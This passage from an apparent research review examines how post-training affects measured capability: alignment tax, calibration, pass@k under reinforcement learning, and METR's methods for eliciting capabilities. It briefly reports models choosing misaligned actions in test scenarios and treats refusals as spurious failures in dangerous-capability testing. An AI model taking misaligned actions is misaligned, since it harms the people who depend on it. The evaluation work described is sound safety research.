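In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) call the same two chat models "base", which can obscure the fact that they had already been post-trained. They trained each on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between pairs of answers, and measured general capability as the average of five benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and maths. Training on all the harmlessness data lowered Llama's average from 76.86 to 71.44 and Qwen's from 81.52 to 80.03. These drops of 5.42 and 1.49 points exclude any earlier gain or loss from Meta's and Alibaba's own post-training.

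When the comparison starts from a chat model, both the earlier and the later model can follow instructions. One prompt is therefore more likely to suit both, and the effort is more closely matched than when comparing a base model with a chat model. However, readers may mistake the result for the total performance lost in turning a base model into an assistant.

Even for a single added step, the loss of capability depends on how the model is trained. Kim and colleagues found that they could reduce the loss by training on only 5% of the preference pairs. They left out pairs in which the model already strongly favoured one answer, pairs in which the two answers differed greatly in length, and pairs whose wording resembled the general-capability data. Llama then lost only 0.93 points. Its alignment score, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher probability, rose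 by 10.82 points, compared with 8.67 on the full data. With a random 5% of the pairs, Llama lost 1.08 points and its alignment score rose by 7.00. Most of the reduction in capability loss therefore apparently came from training on less data, and the selection mainly increased the alignment gain.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) test a method that works mainly before post-training, comparing models trained on different data rather than earlier and later versions of one model. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high. These documents made up about 1% of the text in the version that used them throughout. All the models then went through the same post-training. The finished model without the documents averaged 49% on seven benchmarks, and the three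 versions with them averaged 45% to 47%, which is 2 to 4 percentage points lower.

Tice and colleagues matched their effort well across models. They gave every model the same number of worked examples on a given benchmark, from none to 25, and chose the examples and temperature to suit the group as a whole. The documents also had a large benefit. Before post-training, they cut the rate at which a model chose the misaligned action in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

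It is less clear that alignment caused the lost points. Each version had only one pretraining run, because a run takes about 20,000 GPU hours, so nobody knows how much scores vary by chance. Adding documents throughout pretraining about AI systems behaving badly also lowered the average, to 46%. Two tests account for most of the largest drop. Scores fell from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. PIQA questions have two options, so 55% is barely better than guessing. The cause may well be the reshuffled training data, a possibility Tice and colleagues mention.

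### Whether the tax can be negative

The alignment bonuses Bai and colleagues reported suggest that alignment can add at least as much capability as it removes. Everyday use also supports this, since GPT-4's chat version is far more useful to most people than its base model. Some writers on AI safety therefore argue that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that a technique makes a model both safer and more capable. This matters to them because competing developers would adopt such a technique out of self-interest.

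The usual reply is that post-training bundles together things that need separate prices. Learning to answer questions raises most test scores. Learning to refuse harmful requests probably doesn't. To separate the two, one needs a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no training to refuse. Let B be the base model's score, H the helpful-only model's score, and S the score of the model trained to be both helpful and harmless. Then

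B − S = (B − H) + (H − S).

Suppose the base model scores 40, the helpful-only model 65, and the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness 62. The total tax is −22, a large gain, made up of −25 for helpfulness and +3 for harmlessness. A developer who cared only about capability would stop at the helpful-only model, so that developer still loses 3 points by adding harmlessness training.

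The right figure depends on the question. Preference training came largely out of alignment research, and helpfulness was one of its aims, so someone asking whether that research has been useful can fairly count all 22 points. The 3-point figure is the relevant one for judging whether competition will push developers to skimp on safety. Opportunity cost also matters, because a competitive developer still has a reason to avoid a safety technique that adds 2 points of capability if the same money spent elsewhere would have added 5.

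Kim and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. With their selected data, helpfulness training lowered Llama's score by 0.86 points and harmlessness training lowered it by 0.93. For Qwen, the drops were 0.38 and 0.13. Helpfulness training gave neither model a bonus, presumably because both had already learned to answer questions. Neither run started from a base model or a helpful-only one, so these figures don't estimate B − H or H − S. They do suggest that the bonus comes from initial training in following instructions, and that a study has to start from a real base model to find it.

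### Averaging the old weights with the new

InstructGPT's remedy needed pretraining data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that a much simpler one often works better. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training.)

Lin and colleagues tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on a collection of chatbot conversations to get a first set of weights, θ₀. They then used preference training to get a second set, θ. In this stage, the model generated several answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scored them, and the model trained on the highest-scoring answer before generating a new batch. Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax as the drop in benchmark scores from θ₀ to θ, which excludes any drop caused by the instruction tuning. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French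 translation kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

The remedy was to average the two models weight by weight:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1.

If a weight was 0.8 before preference training and 0.2 after it, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.5, with no further training. Raising α from 0 to 1 shifts the weights from the old model's to the new one's, and each value gives one combination of reward and test scores. Over most of the range, these combinations were better than those from nearly all the other methods Lin and colleagues tried, including stopping early and penalising distance from the old weights. On two of the three groups of tests, averaging also beat replaying pretraining text. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text, about 0.03% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample to cover everything the model could do. They then improved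 the method by giving different blocks of layers their own values of α.

The result doesn't show that the new model still had the lost abilities. At α = 0 the scores recover completely because that is the old model. At any α below 1, the average still includes some of the old weights, which could supply an ability that preference training had removed.

Lin and colleagues' theory further weakens the inference. In their simplified model, each network relies on a set of features, any of which may fail on a given question, and an averaged model can draw on the features of both networks. It could therefore outperform both. Averaging only the early layers improved both the reward and the test scores. Some of the restored score may therefore be a new gain from averaging.

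The averaging shows that much of the alignment tax was avoidable, because some mixtures regained much of the lost score while keeping a good part of the reward. A developer who has both sets of weights can recover those points with almost no effort. A user who has only the chat model can't, so the loss that matters may be different for developers and users.

### Predicting what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, looked for a different kind of loss. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, for example, people saw compound words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was a real English word. The researchers gave a language model the transcript up to a given response. The higher the probability the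 model assigned to the person's actual response, the better its score.

In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. Binz and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. These effects are small, as psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 small, but they are growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the average for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at the task.

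The prompting was fairer than in most comparisons of this kind. Both versions read the same plain-text transcripts. Binz and colleagues also tried the instruction-tuned models with the special formatting that normally separates the turns of a chat, but the models did worse, so the main results use the better of the two formats for them. Still, a transcript is a document to continue, which favours the base model. The researchers did not ask the chat models how a group of participants would divide between the options. Asking this directly might have brought out more of the models' ability, as it did when Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o.

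In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that a model's single most likely answer also matched people's less often after post-training. The poorer match therefore can't be due only to post-trained models putting nearly all their probability on one answer while people vary, since that alone would not make the most likely answer match less often. Supplying the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to any model.

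They describe the result as a form of alignment tax, but whether that name fits depends on the user. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning, and people often make systematic mistakes in reasoning experiments. A developer who trains a model to reason correctly wants it to stop reproducing those mistakes. The change makes the model worse for someone who wants to simulate study participants, and perhaps better for everyone else. Further training does not have to cause this gap. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier and smaller collection of such experiments, predicted responses in new experiments better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28.

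### Facts, and confidence in them

The most dramatic recent figures come from *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), in which Huang, Li and colleagues tested five pairs of open base and chat models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 factual questions. In their main table, every chat model is less accurate than its base model, by 7.6 to 10.7 percentage points. Mistral-7B falls the most, from 52.3% to 41.6%.

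An appendix table covering the same two sets of questions shows gains instead of those large drops. Mistral's accuracy rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on one set and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other, or from about 36% to 48% overall. Every other chat model in that table also scores higher than its base model. The two tables cannot describe the same protocol, and their figures for Mistral's change in accuracy differ by more than 20 points, so it would be unwise to cite this study as evidence of a loss of factual knowledge.

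The evidence on calibration is much more consistent. Huang and colleagues measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the successive pieces of the answer. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. This expected calibration error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. For Mistral it went from 0.097 to 0.378 in the main table, so the chat model's confidence was off by about 38 percentage points on average. It rose sharply for every other pair, in both tables.

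Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its whole post-training. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose intermediate stages are public. In the table below, "confident" means a confidence of at least 95%, and the last column follows from the other two.

| Stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
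| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| Instruction tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| Preference training | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 13.7 times as common. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the final model also gave about four times as many confident answers, and most of them were right. But answers at this level of confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time. The base model met that standard, while the final model's error rate was nearly three times that limit.

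Huang and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism by which preference training could produce confident errors. A common method, direct preference optimisation, has the loss −ln σ(βm), where m measures how far training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, and β is a constant. The slope of this loss with respect to m is −βσ(−βm). Its magnitude shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. When the model doesn't know the answer, a wider gap makes it more confident without adding knowledge. Huang and colleagues tested this by capping m. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. Its accuracy was 47.6% with the cap and 43.8% without it.

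Prompts also explain a good deal of the rise in confident errors. The base models received an instruction and two worked examples, while the chat models received only the instruction, in their usual chat format. In a further condition, the chat models received only the question and a cue to answer.

| Number of confident errors | Base model, two examples | Chat model, bare question | Chat model, chat format |
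|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Dropping the chat format removed 49% of Mistral's extra errors, 66% of Qwen's and 85% of Llama's. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the increase in errors, but by these counts that is barely true of Mistral and not true of Qwen or Llama.

The Mistral row is complete enough to split into a cost in ability and a difference in elicitation. Let the score be the percentage of questions on which a model avoids a confident error. The base model scores 99.72, and the chat model scores 92.68 in its chat format and 96.12 on bare questions. If the permitted effort is limited to these formats, then

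99.72 − 92.68 = (99.72 − 96.12) + (96.12 − 92.68), or 7.04 = 3.60 + 3.44.

About half of the apparent loss therefore comes from elicitation. The other half is close to the upper limit on the loss in ability. Better prompts could raise the base model's score by at most 0.28 points, to 100, and could not lower the chat model's, so the loss in ability cannot exceed 3.88 points. It could be much smaller, since nobody gave the chat model the two worked examples that the base model had. The score is also crude, because a model that was unsure of everything would get 100.

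Some evidence suggests that part of the loss is real. Huang and colleagues tried five ways to reduce confident errors in the chat version of Llama 3 8B without retraining it, and none removed more than 8.3% of the errors. Telling the model to admit uncertainty removed 5.6%, but the model kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. Drawing repeated answers to the same question didn't help much either. A base model's answers tend to agree more when they are right, and this agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78. For chat models the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

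But asking the bare question, which Huang and colleagues did not count among the five remedies, cut the same model's confident errors from 637 to 108, a fall of 83%. It may also have reduced the number of correct answers. Still, if five attempts at elicitation fail to remove a result and a plainer prompt then mostly removes it, that result is a poor basis for saying that the model has lost an ability.

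A difference between a model's benchmark scores before and after post-training shows only that the score changed under a particular protocol. That may be enough for a company choosing between two versions of a product, but it does not show that harmlessness training has removed, say, the model's knowledge of hazardous biology.

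## What repeated sampling shows about reinforcement learning

The number of attempts is also part of a protocol. In Munjal and colleagues' arithmetic tests, base models scored higher than their chat versions when each had 20 attempts at a problem, but the order might have been different with one attempt. Researchers who study reinforcement learning on checkable tasks vary this number to find out whether the training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its old ones more often.

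### Scoring more than one attempt

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. Its pass@1 on that problem is p. Its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that all k attempts are right, a stricter measure of consistency, is pᵏ. A benchmark score is the average of one of these measures over all the problems.

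Pass@1 roughly measures typical performance, since it is the average result of a single attempt. Pass@k at a large k measures reach, the set of problems a model can solve within k attempts. The all-k-correct measure is closer to a floor, the performance a user can count on. Reach differs somewhat from what psychologists call maximal performance, because pass@k gives full credit for one lucky success, while Sackett's definition rules out luck.

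The measures can rank two models differently. In an invented test with two problems, model A solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Model B solves them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

A is much better than B at solving problems in one attempt and at getting four attempts right in a row. B overtakes A at the fourth attempt because more attempts don't help A on the second problem, and by the sixteenth B has solved nearly everything.

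In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the numerator is the number of those groups that contain no correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting p = 1/4 into the earlier formula gives 0.44 instead. Estimates from that formula are too low on average, while the group-counting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. The corresponding estimate for the all-k-correct measure is (c choose k) / (n choose k).

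### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Their maths experiments used base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers to problems from two public training sets. They tested both versions on six maths benchmarks, ranging from grade-school to competition problems.

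The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all six benchmarks. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested models from two other training recipes, and even a trained model's lead of nearly 30 points at one attempt disappeared with enough attempts. They report the same pattern for programming and for questions about images, although most of the models in those tests had been instruction-tuned before the reinforcement learning.

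They conclude that the training sharpens what the base model could already do. It makes solutions that the base model sometimes finds much more likely and rarer ones less likely, so the trained model can no longer solve some problems. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the solutions the trained models wrote, which suggests that those solutions were not new to them. The training therefore brings a model much closer to its ceiling but lowers the ceiling a little. This loss is not an alignment tax, since nobody was training these models to be helpful or harmless, but comparing the models on one attempt per problem would miss it in the same way.

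The comparison put the base models at a disadvantage. Yue and colleagues gave both versions the same prompt with no worked examples, and the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Worked examples would probably have helped them, so the trained models' lead at one attempt looks larger than it should. If anything, the disadvantage makes it more impressive that the base models eventually won.

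Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same convergence in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition. Training raised pass@1 from 10.26% to 19.77%, but at 256 attempts the base model solved 61.64% of the problems and the trained model 61.40%. The trained model's pass@256 was higher at a temperature of 0.6, the setting Zhang and colleagues had used, than at 0.4 or 0.8. This is evidence against the objection that a trained model, whose answers vary less, needs a higher temperature to benefit from many attempts.

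Comparing the models by number of attempts also favors the trained model, because it writes longer answers. Its answers averaged 6,504 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3,248 for the base model. So 128 attempts by the base model used about as many tokens as 64 by the trained one. At that token count the base model had already caught up, solving 52.50% of the problems compared with 51.85% for the trained model.

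### Which choices the training changed

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write answers, but replaced its most likely next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The few inserted tokens had large effects on the text that followed, and the hybrid's answers were nearly as long as the trained model's.

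The trained model usually opened with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other change, raised its pass@1 from 10.00% to 13.23%, about a third of the whole gain. That third looks like a pure difference in elicitation, since anyone could type the word. The figure is rough because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.26% across repeated runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, usually before checking its work. Yet a fixed rule that forced "Wait" at likely places cut the base model's score to 4.48%, so the trained model was apparently better at checking its work when a check was needed.

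The nudges at one token in 25 may carry something the trained model learned, because that model was running at every step to supply them. The result therefore doesn't show that the base model had the ability all along and needed only the nudges. The same objection applies to Lin and colleagues' averaged weights, which also contained part of the model whose ability was in question.

At 256 attempts, the hybrid scored 67.50%, higher than either model. Its lead over the trained model was 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0, but the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern. So it is probably possible to keep the trained model's useful choices without its loss of variety.

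### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the narrowing comes from the supervised tuning that usually precedes reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied different kinds of post-training to copies saved along the way. In supervised tuning, the model learned to imitate written solutions to maths problems. This raised pass@32 on GSM8K considerably, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both. It worked surprisingly early: on a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens of text, it took pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. (Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the reported results leave those out.)

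Bansal and colleagues prompted the base model more fairly than Yue and colleagues did, by giving it eight worked examples. But their explanation does not fit Yue and colleagues' maths results, where the models had skipped supervised tuning and still solved a narrower range of problems after reinforcement learning. The number of attempts may account for some of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, and Yue and colleagues' curves crossed at tens or hundreds, so the small base model might have caught up with more attempts. A model that gets 2% of grade-school problems right also has much more left to learn from reinforcement learning than a strong one does. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning helped less until Bansal and colleagues added more maths to the pretraining text.

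Another of their results is more relevant to claims about an alignment tax. Supervised tuning on maths lowered the average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning on its own left these scores almost unchanged. If that holds for larger models and ordinary instruction data, some losses attributed to preference training or reinforcement learning may come from the supervised tuning that precedes them.

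Yue and colleagues' problems required no information from outside the model. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied models that can search a small set of documents before answering. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model may have to search for the film, read the director's name, and then search for that name. If it may search only once, extra attempts are little help. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction, and they estimate it with the usual formula at each T. (Giving an agent more rounds or tokens is a form of elicitation effort in its own right.)

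Zhai and colleagues tested 100 of these two-step questions, with up to five rounds per attempt. The trained model scored slightly below the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and above it with 64 (81% against 77%). This reverses the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues take it as proof that reinforcement learning can expand what an agent is able to do. The model they call the base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been post-trained, so the result concerns an added stage of post-training.

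The four-point lead is thin evidence, because it consists of five questions gained and one lost. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On 100 maths problems that the training did not cover, three problems moved in each direction, which gives some idea of how much turnover to expect from chance. On a further 100 questions that needed two independent searches, the trained model again gained five and lost one. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The pooled result is better evidence of expansion, but the equal gain on independent searches undercuts Zhai and colleagues' claim that the expansion is specific to questions with dependent searches.

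The contrast with supervised tuning is stronger. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 of the two-step questions within 64 attempts. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained copy did not, while the copy solved only one that the reinforcement-trained model did not.

Part of the dispute is about the word "new". Zhai and colleagues define a model's boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this puts almost every problem inside every model's boundary, because a model that samples freely gives some tiny probability to any text, including a correct solution. But they measured success within 64 attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in 50 will fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time, so a problem may look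 newly solvable when it has only become more likely to be solved. They themselves say training worked by shifting probability among strategies the model already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues mean by sharpening.

### Training for rare successes

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise the average of p across problems. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard problem counts the same as raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 on an easy one, so training may neglect the hard problems. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) raise the average of ln p instead. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so a problem with p = 0.01 gets 90 times the weight of one with p = 0.90. Under GRPO, the method that produced Yue and colleagues' maths models, the harder problem gets only about three times the weight.

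The new goal has an exact connection with repeated sampling:

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Raising ln p therefore means raising the sum of pass@k over every k, with each term weighted by 1/k, whereas the ordinary method keeps only the first term, pass@1. A developer can't compute the infinite sum, so in practice the number of attempts per problem during training determines where it stops.

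Tajwar and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models this way. In seven of eight comparisons, the resulting model had a higher pass@k than both the base model and a GRPO-trained version. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from a popular training goal, which developers can change, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

To test for new abilities, they gave the 4-billion-parameter models 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The base model and the GRPO version each solved 23. The new version solved every problem that either of the others had solved and three more, for a total of 27.

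Those three problems are weaker evidence than they seem. The new version gave 15 correct answers in 12,288 attempts at them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would give about 12. Models do not guess evenly over that range. If they did, the base model would be very unlikely to have missed seven problems in 4,096 attempts each. Still, 15 successes are too few to rule out luck, and Tajwar and colleagues graded only the final answers. They also report that the base model predicted the text of the 15 solutions much less well than that of its own wrong answers, but a model usually predicts another model's text less well than its own. It would have been better to compare the 15 solutions with the new version's wrong answers to the same problems.

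### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Guessing can inflate pass@k in general. On a question with four options, a blind guesser is right a quarter of the time, so its pass@16 is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 0.99. Open-ended questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A model that gives more varied answers also has more chances to be right by luck. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.42 different final answers and the trained model gave 7.98, so some of the base model's success at large k could be due to luck.

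The obvious repair is to count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. If a share q of a model's correct answers rest on sound reasoning, the stricter measure is

1 − (1 − pq)ᵏ,

which is zero for a blind guesser at any k. Yue and colleagues made a small check of this kind by hand. They took the GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read the reasoning behind every correct answer. The base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution to 24 of them. For the trained model the figures were 25 and 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had sound solutions to five of six hard problems, leaving out a seventh that was unclear, and the trained model to four of six.

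These numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that the base models relied more on luck. Yue and colleagues' programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. Applying the repair to thousands of attempts would require an automatic judge of reasoning, and its mistakes would accumulate as guesses do. If it approved 1% of bad solutions, a model guessing at random on four-option questions would still reach a pass@256 of about 47%.

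### Answers that nobody can pick out

Even a sound solution is of little use if nobody can tell it from the many wrong ones. A common way to choose without knowing the answer is to take the most frequent one. Tajwar and colleagues tried this on AIME 2025, with 4,096 attempts per problem. The base model found the right answer to 23 of the 30 problems at least once, but its most frequent answer was right for only seven. For the version trained on ln p, the numbers were 27 and eight. A user without an answer key who chose this way would therefore have missed most of the problems that pass@4096 counts as solved.

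Whether a success rate of one in a thousand counts as an ability depends on how easily answers can be checked. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed reliably under some set of conditions, and a single attempt at that rate is not reliable. But if a program tests every answer, the model and program together have a 63% chance of finding at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts, and a 99% chance in about 4,600. Such a program may already exist for software or for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, but usually not for essays or medical diagnoses.

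The same distinction matters in dangerous-capability evaluations. An attacker can often find out at once whether a piece of code breaks into a system, and may be able to run it hundreds of times on a private copy, so pass@k at a high k is a reasonable measure of that risk. It would greatly exaggerate the risk from instructions for growing a pathogen, because someone following them cannot try a thousand versions.

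An average pass@1 is not enough to work out the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose a model scores 1% on a set of 100 hacking tasks. If it has a 1% chance on every task, it will solve about 63% of them when given 100 attempts at each. If instead it always solves one task and never solves the others, it will still solve only 1%. Evaluators need the success rate on each task, and many attempts per task to estimate it.

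Rare successes also matter because a developer who has an answer key can train the model on them. Bansal and colleagues found that the higher a base model's pass@k on a benchmark, the higher its score after reinforcement learning. Whether such training reveals an ability or teaches it remains open, but a base model's occasional successes are evidence of what it could soon be trained to do routinely.

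### How low the floor is

For most users, it matters more that a model answers correctly every time than that it can answer correctly at least once in several attempts. Someone who relies on an assistant to read invoices isn't helped by knowing that one attempt in four would have been right. Sharpening should make models more reliable, because pᵏ, the chance of k correct answers in a row, grows quickly when p is already high. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the chance of ten correct answers in a row from 35% to 90%.

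*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in families of four close variants. On a single attempt, the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. In four attempts, all five solved every family at least once. When all four attempts within a family had to be right, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the score for at least one right answer in four and the score for four out of four ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

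For the best models, this drop is about what we would expect from their single-attempt scores. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right 88.5% of the time. If the errors had come from a few families that a model could never solve, the strict score would have stayed near 97%, and the lenient score would have fallen short of 100%. So these models seem able to do every kind of task in the exam but make occasional errors on many of them. The errors are spread unevenly across subjects. Visual perception was involved in 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

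Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often a leading model fails on easy questions in general. They also compared finished models only with one another, not with their base models, so it remains unclear how much post-training had improved the models' worst performance. Still, the failures are striking because a Google DeepMind system had already performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest. All five leading models would have received a perfect score on a benchmark that counted the best of four attempts.

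## Experiments that vary the effort spent on eliciting ability

Besides running a model many times on the same problem, an evaluator can put more effort into eliciting its ability by improving the prompt, supplying better tools, or letting each attempt run longer. A few groups have varied these factors on a fixed set of tasks to see how far a low score rises.

### METR's study of GPT-4

METR, a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. It wanted to know how much safety margin to add to a test result, since a developer, or a thief who stole the weights, might improve the model after the test. METR built agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The simplest scaffold let the model run commands on a computer and read the output.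 The 195 tasks came in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, and answering hard science questions with access to the web. Each attempt could use 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. The agents' success rates had levelled off by that limit.

The base model got a short demonstration of an agent at work and succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and added a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once someone has competently trained it to act as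 an agent.

The jump from 5% to 30% with post-training is about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold, but the study can't show how much ability post-training added, or whether it removed any. METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model, and thinks better results were probably possible. Its later scaffolds came out of about a year of work, and it ran all of them with post-trained models. The 5% is therefore a fair estimate of what someone gets from the base model after a day or two, rather than of the most it can do. The choice of tasks also favoured the post-trained versions. For some families, METR first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, another post-trained model, and kept the family only if that agent had some success.

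More work on a scaffold does not always help. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. When METR repeated this kind of check in February 2026, the specialised coding scaffolds Claude Code and Codex did not seem to beat its default scaffolds for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

*ReCreate* (2026) argues the opposite, that scaffolds hold models back. It compares five leading scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, and the five together solved 184. The paper treats the 37 extra problems as ability that a better scaffold could recover, but some of them were probably solved by luck, since running a single scaffold five times would also solve more problems than running it once.

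*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) provides better evidence that effort spent on a scaffold can improve performance. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose average score rose from 0.711 when Opus reasoned least about the scaffold to 0.856 when it reasoned most. Evaluators can apparently now have another model do some of the skilled work of elicitation.

### Which failures to repair

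No evaluator can try everything a determined user might try later. METR's elicitation guidelines therefore propose doing some basic work, looking at the failures that remain, and judging how easily someone else could fix each one. The basic work includes training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. How evaluators should treat the remaining failures depends on the kind of failure.

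| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, ignores the required format, or gives up with most of its tokens unspent | Fix it | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important cases | Leave what remains, or treat it as spurious |

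A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and one simple fix works on nearly all tasks. To recognize one, METR suggests looking for a mistake that an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct, and that the model makes repeatedly in the same direction, for example by always assuming that a task is easier than it is. A trade-off also has an easy fix for any particular task, but the same fix may do harm on others. Telling the over-careful model to hurry would help it on this task but cause errors on tasks that need checking.

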